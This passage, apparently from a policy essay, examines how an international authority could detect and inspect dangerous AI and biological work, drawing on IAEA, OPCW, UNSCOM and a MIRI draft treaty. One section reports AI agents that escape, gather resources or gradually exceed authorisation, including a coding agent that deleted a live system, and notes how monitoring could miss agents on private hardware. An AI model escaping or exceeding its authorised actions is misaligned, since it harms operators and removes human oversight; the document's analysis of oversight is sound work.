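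Research into better training methods is harder still to detect. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), it needs relatively few chips, and nothing else it uses has a notable physical footprint. An authority could monitor the researchers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The authority could interview them, keep track of who employs them, and investigate if several disappeared from public life at once. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference in 1942, when he suspected that America was working on an atomic bomb because its physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

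### Signs that an AI is out of control

A register of chips would not reveal that an AI system in a legal data centre had begun to act against its operators' wishes. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 traces that such a system might leave. In the first of two situations they consider, an AI agent escapes and gathers resources for itself. In the second, an agent stays where its owners put it but gradually does more than anyone authorised. They regard the second as the nearer danger because it needs no new capability. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent told to fix a routine bug instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

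Bollinger and colleagues give priority to three signals:

- conversations that users publish in which an AI deceives or manipulates them
- unexpected network connections, or copies of an AI system on other computers
- a gap between what an AI tells its operators and what it actually does

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already tried searching published transcripts for signs of danger. Its Loss of Control Observatory examined over 183,000 of them and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period. The incidents are useful evidence because they come from real use, but the rise is hard to interpret, because people were also using AI more and may have become more eager to publish its strangest failures.

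An emergency body would probably care most about the second signal, since it might catch an escape while it was happening. An agent that relies on one of the most capable models has to send its requests to one of a few cloud providers, where somebody could notice them. Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders could monitor all three signals without help from AI companies, but they also rate detecting unexpected connections as hardly feasible unless regulators can get access to private data. The second judgement seems right, because the cloud providers hold the records of those requests. The researchers accept that open sources alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The authority would therefore need a legal right to see the providers' records, though these wouldn't reveal an agent that ran entirely on its own hardware.

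One proposal is for an international monitoring network that governments, universities and volunteers could all contribute to. It would not respond to emergencies, on the grounds that a body with both jobs might do neither well. This is an argument against the basic idea of the x-risk police, which would combine detection and response in one body. Separating them would also give analysts less reason to exaggerate a threat to justify their colleagues' budget. The drawback is that the network would have to hand its findings to a separate response body, at a time when an AI might be copying itself to new machines.

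### Whistleblowers

People inside a secret project can report things that no satellite could see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) argues that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer had divided its chips among many small sites. Informing is dangerous, though, and Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty or the IAEA's safeguards protects informants from their own governments.

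Article X of the MIRI draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, from employees to suppliers, as well as their families and close associates. Members must prevent retaliation, and any contract that forbids a protected disclosure is void. The authority and its members must keep secure channels open for reports, which can be anonymous. Members must also offer whistleblowers asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange a safe journey. The asylum clause has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but warned that this could look like bribing citizens to betray their countries.

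The system works much better when many people know the secret. Suppose each insider has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 insiders, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 percent. With 10, it is 18 percent. Whistleblowers would therefore probably expose a large state programme but miss a small group, which is the case that worried Bostrom most.

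### Should it have its own spies?

An authority could employ its own spies and operate its own satellites, or it could rely on what its member states choose to tell it. Collecting its own intelligence would make it less dependent on governments' goodwill, but it would be expensive, and few states would welcome foreign spies, even for a good cause.

Under the MIRI draft, the authority would depend on its members for intelligence. Members would monitor one another with national technical means (their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing) and would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or conceal anything from it. The Coalition Technical Body's Information Consolidation division would receive the results, along with members' declarations and whistleblowers' reports. The draft also encourages members to spy on countries outside the agreement, but doesn't require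 it.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for not creating an independent spy service. Nobody has ever required an international body to build one of the necessary quality, and it seems unnecessary because every member already has a strong interest in finding out whether anyone is building a superintelligence. Members do have that interest, but a state might keep what it learns secret to protect a source or to avoid embarrassing an ally.

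The draft also gives smaller members a reason to stay silent. The Technical Body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a small country reported what it had learned from a source inside a secret Chinese project, the report would go to Beijing. The same article requires the Technical Body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it doesn't settle which rule prevails. The access is unfiltered because Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on reaching their own conclusions. Negotiators would still have to rewrite this clause before anyone could safely report a secret about either power.

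The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, shows how depending on governments for intelligence can ruin an institution's reputation. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed American U-2 spy planes and experts from national governments, and received information from several intelligence agencies, including Israel's. To learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons work, UNSCOM teams also began intercepting Iraqi security communications with equipment that governments supplied. The security forces that hid the evidence also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts could help inspectors find documents or help a foreign government overthrow him.

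Scott Ritter, an American inspector, resigned in August 1998 and soon spoke publicly about the cooperation with Israel. In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence against the Iraqi government. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had also eavesdropped on the Iraqi military through UNSCOM's equipment without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and many people now concluded that it had been at least partly right. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. Iraqi obstruction and divisions in the Council might have ended it anyway, but the revelations made it much harder to defend. Its successor hired inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments,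 and its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors.

The IAEA has also relied on its members' intelligence, with less damage, partly because it can compare what they supply with its own measurements. In 1992 its samples from North Korea suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and American satellite images showed two sites where it might have hidden the waste. The agency demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. In 2003 the agency examined documents from a member government about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and found that they were forged. It had more trouble with documents about suspected weapons work in Iran, because some of the governments that supplied them would not let it give Iran copies, and Iran dismissed the documents as fabrications.

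A sensible authority would therefore rely on national agencies for spying but employ enough analysts of its own to check the results, using commercial satellite images, public records and samples from its own inspections. It would also need Blix's rule that intelligence should go from national agencies to the inspectors and not back. The MIRI draft breaks this rule by sending everything to two of the world's largest intelligence communities.

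### Most alarms would be false

Suppose the authority watches 10,000 laboratories, of which 5 are dangerous. Its screening flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the others. Screening this accurate would be excellent by the standards of intelligence work.

| | Number | Flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous laboratories | 5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless laboratories | 9,995 | about 100 |

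Only about 4 percent of the roughly 104 flagged laboratories are dangerous, because there are so many harmless laboratories that even 1 percent of them greatly outnumber the dangerous ones. A flag still raises the chance that a given laboratory is dangerous from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 23, which is enough to justify a phone call or a request for purchase records. But an authority that sent armed police to every flagged site would raid more than twenty harmless laboratories for each dangerous one, and would soon lose the cooperation it depends on for most of its information.

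Inspecting all of them would be slow as well. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one member's territory, so inspecting 50 flagged sites in one country would take two and a half years. A second check from a different kind of source would help much more. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 4 dangerous laboratories and 1 harmless one would fail both. But two governments that repeat the same defector's story provide only one independent piece of evidence, and an authority that does not know its members' sources may be unable to tell.

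The second check also raises the chance of missing a dangerous laboratory. The chance that at least one of the five escapes suspicion is 41 percent after the first check and 65 percent after both. The authority should therefore keep watching the sites that fail only one check, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

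## How inspectors would get into a suspected laboratory

Inspectors eventually have to enter the flagged sites to find out which are dangerous. International bodies already have various rights of entry, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Trigger | Notice | Can the host refuse? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | a complaint to the UN Security Council | no fixed period | the treaty has no inspectors to refuse | one complaint, in 2022, which failed |
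| WHO mission | an outbreak, plus the host's agreement | often weeks | yes | many missions, including Wuhan in 2021 |
| IAEA routine inspection | a regular schedule | a week or 24 hours, sometimes none | no, but it covers only declared sites | constant use |
| IAEA complementary access | a check for undeclared nuclear work | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already on the site | no, if the state has accepted the additional protocol | regular use |
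| IAEA special inspection | the agency's judgement that a state's information is inadequate | short, after consultation | not legally, but North Korea did | Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993 |
| Chemical challenge inspection | another member's request | at least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | no | none up to July 2025 |
| UN inspections in Iraq | the inspectors' own choice | none | no | about 250 missions in 1991–1998, 731 inspections in 2002–2003 |

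### Biology has the weakest rights

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American money. Only Russia and China voted to investigate. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts, but only after an alleged biological attack and with the host country's permission.

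From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) tried to add a protocol with declarations, visits and short-notice investigations. In the negotiating text of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), "verification" and the "future Organization" that would receive the declarations were still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's compromise draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Both objections have some force, but they are hard to satisfy together because an inspection that reveals less is also easier to cheat.

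Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the group's final report, with five working days left, on 7–11 December, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because the group decides by consensus and some members still have objections. Iran and Russia have raised theirs in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. Controls on exports of biological materials and technology are especially contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They have little to do with inspection, but disagreement over them could still block the whole report.

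Even complete success would not produce any inspectors, because on verification the report would only create another working group to continue the discussion. According to a United Nations transcript, one proposal is for the group to discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery.

The WHO can send investigators, but only if the host government agrees. In the search for the origin of COVID-19, an international team reached Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and spent two of its four weeks in quarantine. Its visit to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory suspected of leaking the virus, lasted about three and a half hours. The team asked for the individual records of 174 early patients but received only summaries. In a joint report, the team and Chinese scientists called a laboratory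 accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough. In July 2021 China refused a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories. Four years later the WHO's advisory group on the virus's origin still lacked hundreds of early genetic sequences and information on the laboratories' biosafety. The group thought most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but it could not rule out a leak.

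In April 2020 the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for health investigators to have powers like those of weapons inspectors. China objected angrily and within weeks put heavy tariffs on Australian barley. A year later the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of the pandemic at the WHO's request, recommended short-notice access to sites and standing visas for international experts. Governments have not agreed to this, and both the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations and the 2025 pandemic agreement leave entry to the host country's consent.

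A right of entry would probably have been more useful for investigating the laboratory than the animals sold at the Huanan market, where many of the first patients had worked or shopped. Officials closed the market on 1 January 2020, the day after the WHO first heard of the outbreak, so even inspectors who left immediately would have missed the animals. Freezer inventories, notebooks and blood samples from laboratory staff would have lasted longer.

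Proposed biosecurity bodies would not necessarily have stronger rights to enter laboratories. In 2020 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety that would answer to the Security Council, but he did not define its powers of entry. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin. It could start analysing public data without permission, but its teams would need the host country's consent to visit.

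### Nuclear inspections

IAEA inspectors' rights apply mostly at places the state has declared. In a routine inspection, they check the nuclear material at agreed points in a plant against the state's accounts. These inspections missed a large weapons programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, although some of the secret work took place near buildings that inspectors were visiting. The agency responded with an additional protocol, now in force in more than 140 states, which gives inspectors "complementary access" to many other places and lets them take swabs there.

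The agency's broadest power is the special inspection, which can in principle take inspectors to any relevant site. Romania invited one in 1992, after its communist government fell. North Korea, whose plutonium accounts did not match the agency's samples, refused one in February 1993 and announced in March that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In May the Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the country's reactors and postponed the inspection for years. Inspectors never examined the waste at the two suspected sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

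The IAEA had investigated well and its legal position was strong, but it could not force its way in. The experience may also have made the agency cautious. It suspected that a building Israel destroyed in Syria in 2007 had been a reactor, but it did not demand a special inspection.

### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if a large majority votes to do so within 12 hours. The treaty's annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets a timetable in hours. The latest permitted times for an undeclared site, with the minimum notice, are:

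| Hours after the host learns which site it is | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | inspectors arrive in the country |
| 24 | the host starts to record vehicles leaving the site |
| 48 | inspectors reach the perimeter, watch the exits and may take air, soil and wipe samples |
| 120 | inspectors enter the site |
| 204 | the inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A stubborn host could keep inspectors out for five days, whereas most declared chemical plants must admit them within about 39 hours. For the first of those five days, nobody has to record what leaves the site. Inspectors at the perimeter may search departing goods vehicles, but not people or private cars. These gaps matter less for chemical weapons than they might seem to, because a militarily useful stock weighs tonnes and leaves traces. In August 2013, UN investigators reached the Damascus suburb of Ghouta five days after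 a chemical attack and still found sarin in the soil and signs of it in survivors' blood.

Inside the site, managed access rules allow the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. The host may also limit how many buildings inspectors can enter and let them choose which ones. If one of 20 buildings contains the illegal work, inspectors who pick five at random have a 25 percent chance of including it. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it shields is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

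Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work in a real dispute. No member requested one between 1997, when the treaty came into force, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have had suspicions, but a request may reveal a source, invites the accused to demand an inspection in return, and embarrasses the accuser if the inspectors find nothing. The treaty does not let the OPCW's staff start an investigation themselves, as the organisation's head reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

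Even serious recent allegations have led first to milder steps. In November 2026, after the *Washington Post* reported that Sudan had a secret stock of chlorine weapons, some members asked Sudan for clarification, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media. The OPCW offered technical help with an investigation.

Long disuse has also left practical gaps. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, 20 had given no usable answer about visas, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget.

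Syria illustrates a different weakness, because good access to declared sites there did little to help inspectors find undeclared ones. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and let inspectors watch the destruction of the weapons it declared. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated much more fully, and it became clear how much the old declarations might have left out. According to the OPCW (2026), more than 100 locations may have been part of the chemical programme, and its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that 42 undeclared aerial bombs were found, and that inspectors verified their destruction in August.

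### Iraq, where inspectors could go anywhere

The strongest inspection powers so far applied only to Iraq, after its defeat in the Gulf War. The Security Council gave the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) the right to enter any site in the country without notice, while the IAEA handled nuclear inspections. UNSCOM sent about 250 missions between 1991 and 1998 and supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its links to intelligence agencies later helped to ruin it.

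The inspectors had the right to enter, but Iraq didn't always let them in. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held 44 of them in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to hand back documents about the nuclear programme. In July 1992 a team waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks. When inspectors finally searched the building, they found nothing important.

The biological programme took longest to expose. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, a plant in the desert near Baghdad, in 1991. Iraq later said that the plant made animal feed, and the equipment was consistent with that. The best evidence came from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995, unable to explain the difference, Iraq admitted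 that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam the following year.

UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. It made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which were new to inspectors. This time Iraq let inspectors into most sites promptly, while American and British troops gathered on its border. The inspectors found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew further than the rules allowed, and they oversaw the destruction of about 70 of the missiles. They found no stocks of biological or chemical weapons. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and their own search found no stocks either.

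The inspectors had been right, but four months of finding nothing did not convince governments that already believed Iraq was hiding weapons. A worldwide authority would have the same difficulty whenever it cleared a site. It would also struggle to obtain similar powers, since Iraq accepted them after losing a war and complied best when another war was imminent.

### The challenge inspection in the MIRI draft

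Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspection on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but made it faster to carry out and easier to block. A member with credible information about dangerous AI activities can request an inspection, and the Executive Council can also propose one. The Council must approve by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. (*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require only a majority of a 15-member council.) The host must give access within 24 hours of approval. During that time, members may watch the site, and officials may search both people and vehicles as they leave.

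The inspected member and the member that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The Coalition Technical Body would keep lists of approved people so that disputes over names don't delay an inspection. The draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in each member's territory, although the Council could change the number by consensus. The same limit applies to China and Luxembourg, so it is generous for small countries but tight for the two that have most of the relevant data centres.

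A suspected country may also get more warning than the 24 hours. The United States and China sit on the Council, so each would hear of a request against it before the Council decided. Under the draft's separate procedure for disputes, a member can first raise its concern with the suspect, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. A member that began this way would give the suspect almost a week's warning. The draft also requires only that the officials who carry out searches at the gate come from "a Party". In the first hours, the only officials close enough would often be the host's own police.

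### What could disappear in a day

In a pathogen laboratory, 24 hours is plenty of time to get rid of the most important evidence. An autoclave, which sterilises waste with pressurised steam, can kill a culture in about an hour. Bleach destroys microbes on a bench, along with most of the DNA that would identify them. One frozen vial may hold the product of several years' work, and somebody could use it to grow the virus again elsewhere. A search at the gate might find the vial, but it wouldn't stop anyone from emailing the virus's genome sequence.

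Traces of nuclear work are much harder to remove. In 2003 Iran delayed the IAEA's sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium.

Some biological evidence does last. Sealed rooms and their air-handling systems stay in place, staff may have antibodies to the microbes they work with, and suppliers keep records of the equipment, animals and synthetic DNA they have sold. People can also give secrets away. When British and American experts visited the Soviet institute Vector in January 1991, a technician let slip to one of the British inspectors, David Kelly, that the institute was working on smallpox. After anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples from the victims, which helped to establish the cause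 of the outbreak in the early 1990s. Inspectors should therefore have the right to interview staff and visit local hospitals as well as search the laboratory.

The hardware in a large data centre would be difficult to move past a watched gate unnoticed. Ten thousand H100 chips fill about 1,250 servers of 130 kilograms each, or more than 160 tonnes. A hundred chips with their servers weigh less than two tonnes, so one small lorry could take them away before the watch began. Even while the gate was watched, operators inside could easily wipe the logs and copy the AI model onto a portable drive, since a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up only a terabyte.

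If the operators started a forbidden training run when the Council called for the inspection, they might even finish it, or almost finish it, by the time inspectors arrived, since ten thousand H100s can reach the draft's training limit in about a day. A challenge inspection is therefore much better at finding undeclared chips than at catching the misuse of declared ones. For declared chips, Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring, at first with inspectors who have permanent physical access. They point out that with current technology nobody can verify how chips are being used without first knowing where they are.

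### What inspectors could establish inside

Inspectors who found a hidden data centre could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with factory records and check how the servers are connected. They would not need to know what the chips had computed, because an unmonitored cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is itself a violation.

A dangerous virus in a freezer is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because vaccine makers need dangerous viruses too. The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector has to judge what the work is for. The quantities at Al Hakam eventually exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme, but an attacker using a virus that spreads from person to person would not need a stockpile. Inspectors would have to look for things that don't fit the laboratory's explanation,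 such as a vaccine project with no plans for a vaccine trial, or equipment for testing how well a microbe survives in the air. Such findings would usually justify further questions rather than closing the laboratory.

The authority would be in a stronger position if its biological rules were more like the limit on chips. For example, members could forbid laboratories from making certain changes to certain families of viruses without a licence. An unlicensed virus with one of those changes would then be a violation, whatever the scientists said they wanted it for. The list of restricted changes would need constant revision, and publishing it could give terrorists ideas.

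The fear of losing secrets limits inspections of both biological and AI laboratories. A drug company may have spent years developing the strain that makes its product, and the weights of a leading AI model are worth billions of dollars to a competitor. States also worry about exposing secrets at their biodefence and military sites. The measures that protect secrets in a chemical plant work badly in these laboratories. If inspectors may test samples only for microbes on a list, they will miss a newly engineered one. Inspectors can do most of their work in a chemical plant with the computers logged off, but in a data centre this would hide most of what they came to see.

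The MIRI draft requires inspectors to protect sensitive information and tell the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement. But the United States and China would see the inspection results unfiltered, like everything else the Technical Body receives. A French or Japanese company could therefore keep its secrets from those two governments only if the inspectors left them out of their notes.

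A machine could do some of the inspecting instead. For instance, a sealed DNA sequencer could check a laboratory's samples for forbidden genetic changes, report only whether it had found any, and erase the rest of the data. The host would have to trust that the machine was not recording the laboratory's secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that the host had not tampered with it. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed devices on the same principle, called information barriers, to check plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing the weapons' design. They built working prototypes, but neither government put them into use.

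## Who would declare an emergency, and on what evidence

Inspectors might report that a freezer holds an unlicensed virus, or that a data centre has more chips than its owner declared. Somebody then has to decide whether the finding is an emergency. The table compares four ways of deciding, three from existing institutions and one from the MIRI draft.

| Decision | Evidence required | Who decides | If they cannot agree | What it unlocks |
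|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO health emergency | an extraordinary event that endangers other countries | one official, after expert advice | the official decides anyway | an alarm and non-binding advice |
| Chemical challenge inspection | a member's request, unless clearly abusive | a council of 41 states | the inspection goes ahead | entry to one site |
| MIRI draft's Executive Council | "credible information" for an inspection | the United States and China, by consensus | nothing happens | inspections, extra restrictions, a call for sanctions |
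| UN Security Council | a threat to the peace | 15 states, five of them with a veto | nothing happens | binding sanctions or force |

International decisions that are easier to reach have less force. States let the head of the WHO declare an emergency alone because the declaration obliges them to do very little. An authority whose head could close a foreign laboratory would have the WHO's speed and some of the Security Council's force, a combination no worldwide body has.

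### One official decides

The WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern when an extraordinary event puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General usually asks a committee of outside experts for advice first, but need not follow it. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's members opposed doing so and six supported it.

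Waiting for experts can delay a declaration. During an Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo, the committee met three times between October 2018 and June 2019 without recommending one. It recommended a declaration in July 2019, after more than 1,600 people had died.

The Regulations also let the Director-General declare an emergency at once if the affected governments agree that there is one, and consult the committee afterwards about what to recommend. If the governments still disagree after 48 hours, the committee must give its view first, but the governments cannot block the declaration.

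Tedros declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus on 17 May 2026, after consulting the health ministers of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to his remarks, published by WHO (2026), he was the first Director-General to do so before convening the committee. The WHO Regional Office for Africa dates the laboratory confirmation of the virus to 15 May, so the decision took about two days. Health Policy Watch reported that the committee, which first met on 19 May, rated the risk as high in the region but low worldwide.

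The virus had already been spreading for about three months, so a faster vote would have gained almost nothing. The prompt declaration also did not contain the outbreak, which had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by mid-November, according to WHO (2026). The speed depended on two governments cooperating. A government hiding an accident at its own laboratory would probably use the full 48 hours.

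Since 19 September 2025, the date that Burci (2026) gives in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, the Director-General has been able to declare a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) sets four conditions for it, all of which an infectious disease must meet:

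- It has spread widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can cope with, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action by whole governments and societies.

A Director-General could in principle declare a pandemic emergency over a handful of cases of an engineered virus, because "high risk" is enough to meet the first three criteria. But the declaration would not let the WHO close a laboratory. The amended Regulations still define the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice", and their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures.

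### Action unless most members object

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it, whereas action usually needs a vote in favour. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41, who must decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. An absent or undecided member therefore in effect supports the inspection, and the accused state's allies cannot block it by delaying the vote.

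This rule lets weak accusations through, which is tolerable because a needless inspection does limited harm. Few people would want the same rule for air strikes, where an attack would go ahead unless 31 governments objected within 12 hours. The rule also cannot help while governments remain unwilling to request inspections.

### Consensus, with a thirty-day exception

The MIRI draft's consensus rule for its Executive Council protects the United States and China from being outvoted by each other's allies, but it also lets either country stop the Council from acting.

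Existing agreements show how consensus can fail. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia was accused of blocking updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use technology. They also report that the commission of American and Russian officials overseeing the New START nuclear treaty stopped holding sessions after October 2021 because Russia would not meet. A member of such a body can therefore block a decision by staying away, without voting against it.

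Scher and colleagues would let the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body act before the Council agrees if waiting would pose a security risk. The Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

A sudden improvement in training methods would be a good reason to use this power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another advance of that size, 16 unmonitored H100s could achieve in just over three months what the draft assumes would take them two years. The Director-General could respond by lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to two and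 the training limit from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The draft leaves unclear whether a Council member could use its veto over the Technical Body during the thirty days. If so, the emergency power might last only a few hours. The draft also does not forbid the Director-General from issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day, which could make a temporary power permanent.

The Technical Body has more direct power over a single training run. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can do this only for runs it already monitors, so it could not pause a secret project.

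### The veto

The Security Council can order binding measures if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

The UN Security Council can act quickly. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. In September 2014 it unanimously called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so its mandate can extend to disease. But it did not pass its first resolution on COVID-19 until July 2020, partly because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the WHO.

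The Council is slower still when another body has to establish the facts first. Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA cannot punish violations itself. Its 35-member board can only refer them to the Council. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. A permanent member can also protect an ally, as Russia and China did in February 2017 when they vetoed sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria.

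A simple model shows how choosing among the four rules makes one kind of mistake less likely and another more likely. Suppose each decision-maker, independently of the others, recognises a real danger 80 percent of the time and mistakes a false alarm for one 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that the Council's ten other members go along with the five permanent ones.

| Rule | Acts on a real danger | Acts on a false alarm |
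|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 80% | 20% |
| Action unless 31 of 41 object | almost 100% | 18% |
| Two members must agree | 64% | 4% |
| Five powers must agree | 33% | 0.03% |

The chemical weapons rule produces fewer false alarms than the single official and misses fewer real dangers, because it pools many judgements. The five-power rule almost never produces a false alarm, but it misses two out of three real dangers. In practice, governments often rely on the same intelligence, so their mistakes would not be independent, and they vote according to their interests. If the accused state has a veto, the chance of action against it is almost zero, however good the evidence.

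### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed to remove the veto where it mattered most. The plan began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They relied on warning rather than punishment. If a state seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and other states would have time to respond before it had built many bombs.

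President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch took it to the United Nations on 14 June. He had added swift and certain punishment for violators and insisted that no veto should protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would remain. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet agreement, which it never got, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

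Moscow had several reasons to refuse. The authority would have surveyed Soviet uranium and opened Soviet territory to foreigners while America still had bombs, and most of its members would probably have sided with Washington. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the conclusion of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Stalin was already building a bomb, so he might well have refused even a fairer offer.

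Acheson thought the punishment clause added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. The only way to punish a great power was to go to war with it, and a vote in an international body would not make that war less terrible. Abolishing the veto would matter more against a weaker state with a powerful protector, such as Syria in 2017, because other countries could enforce the decision without fighting a great power directly.

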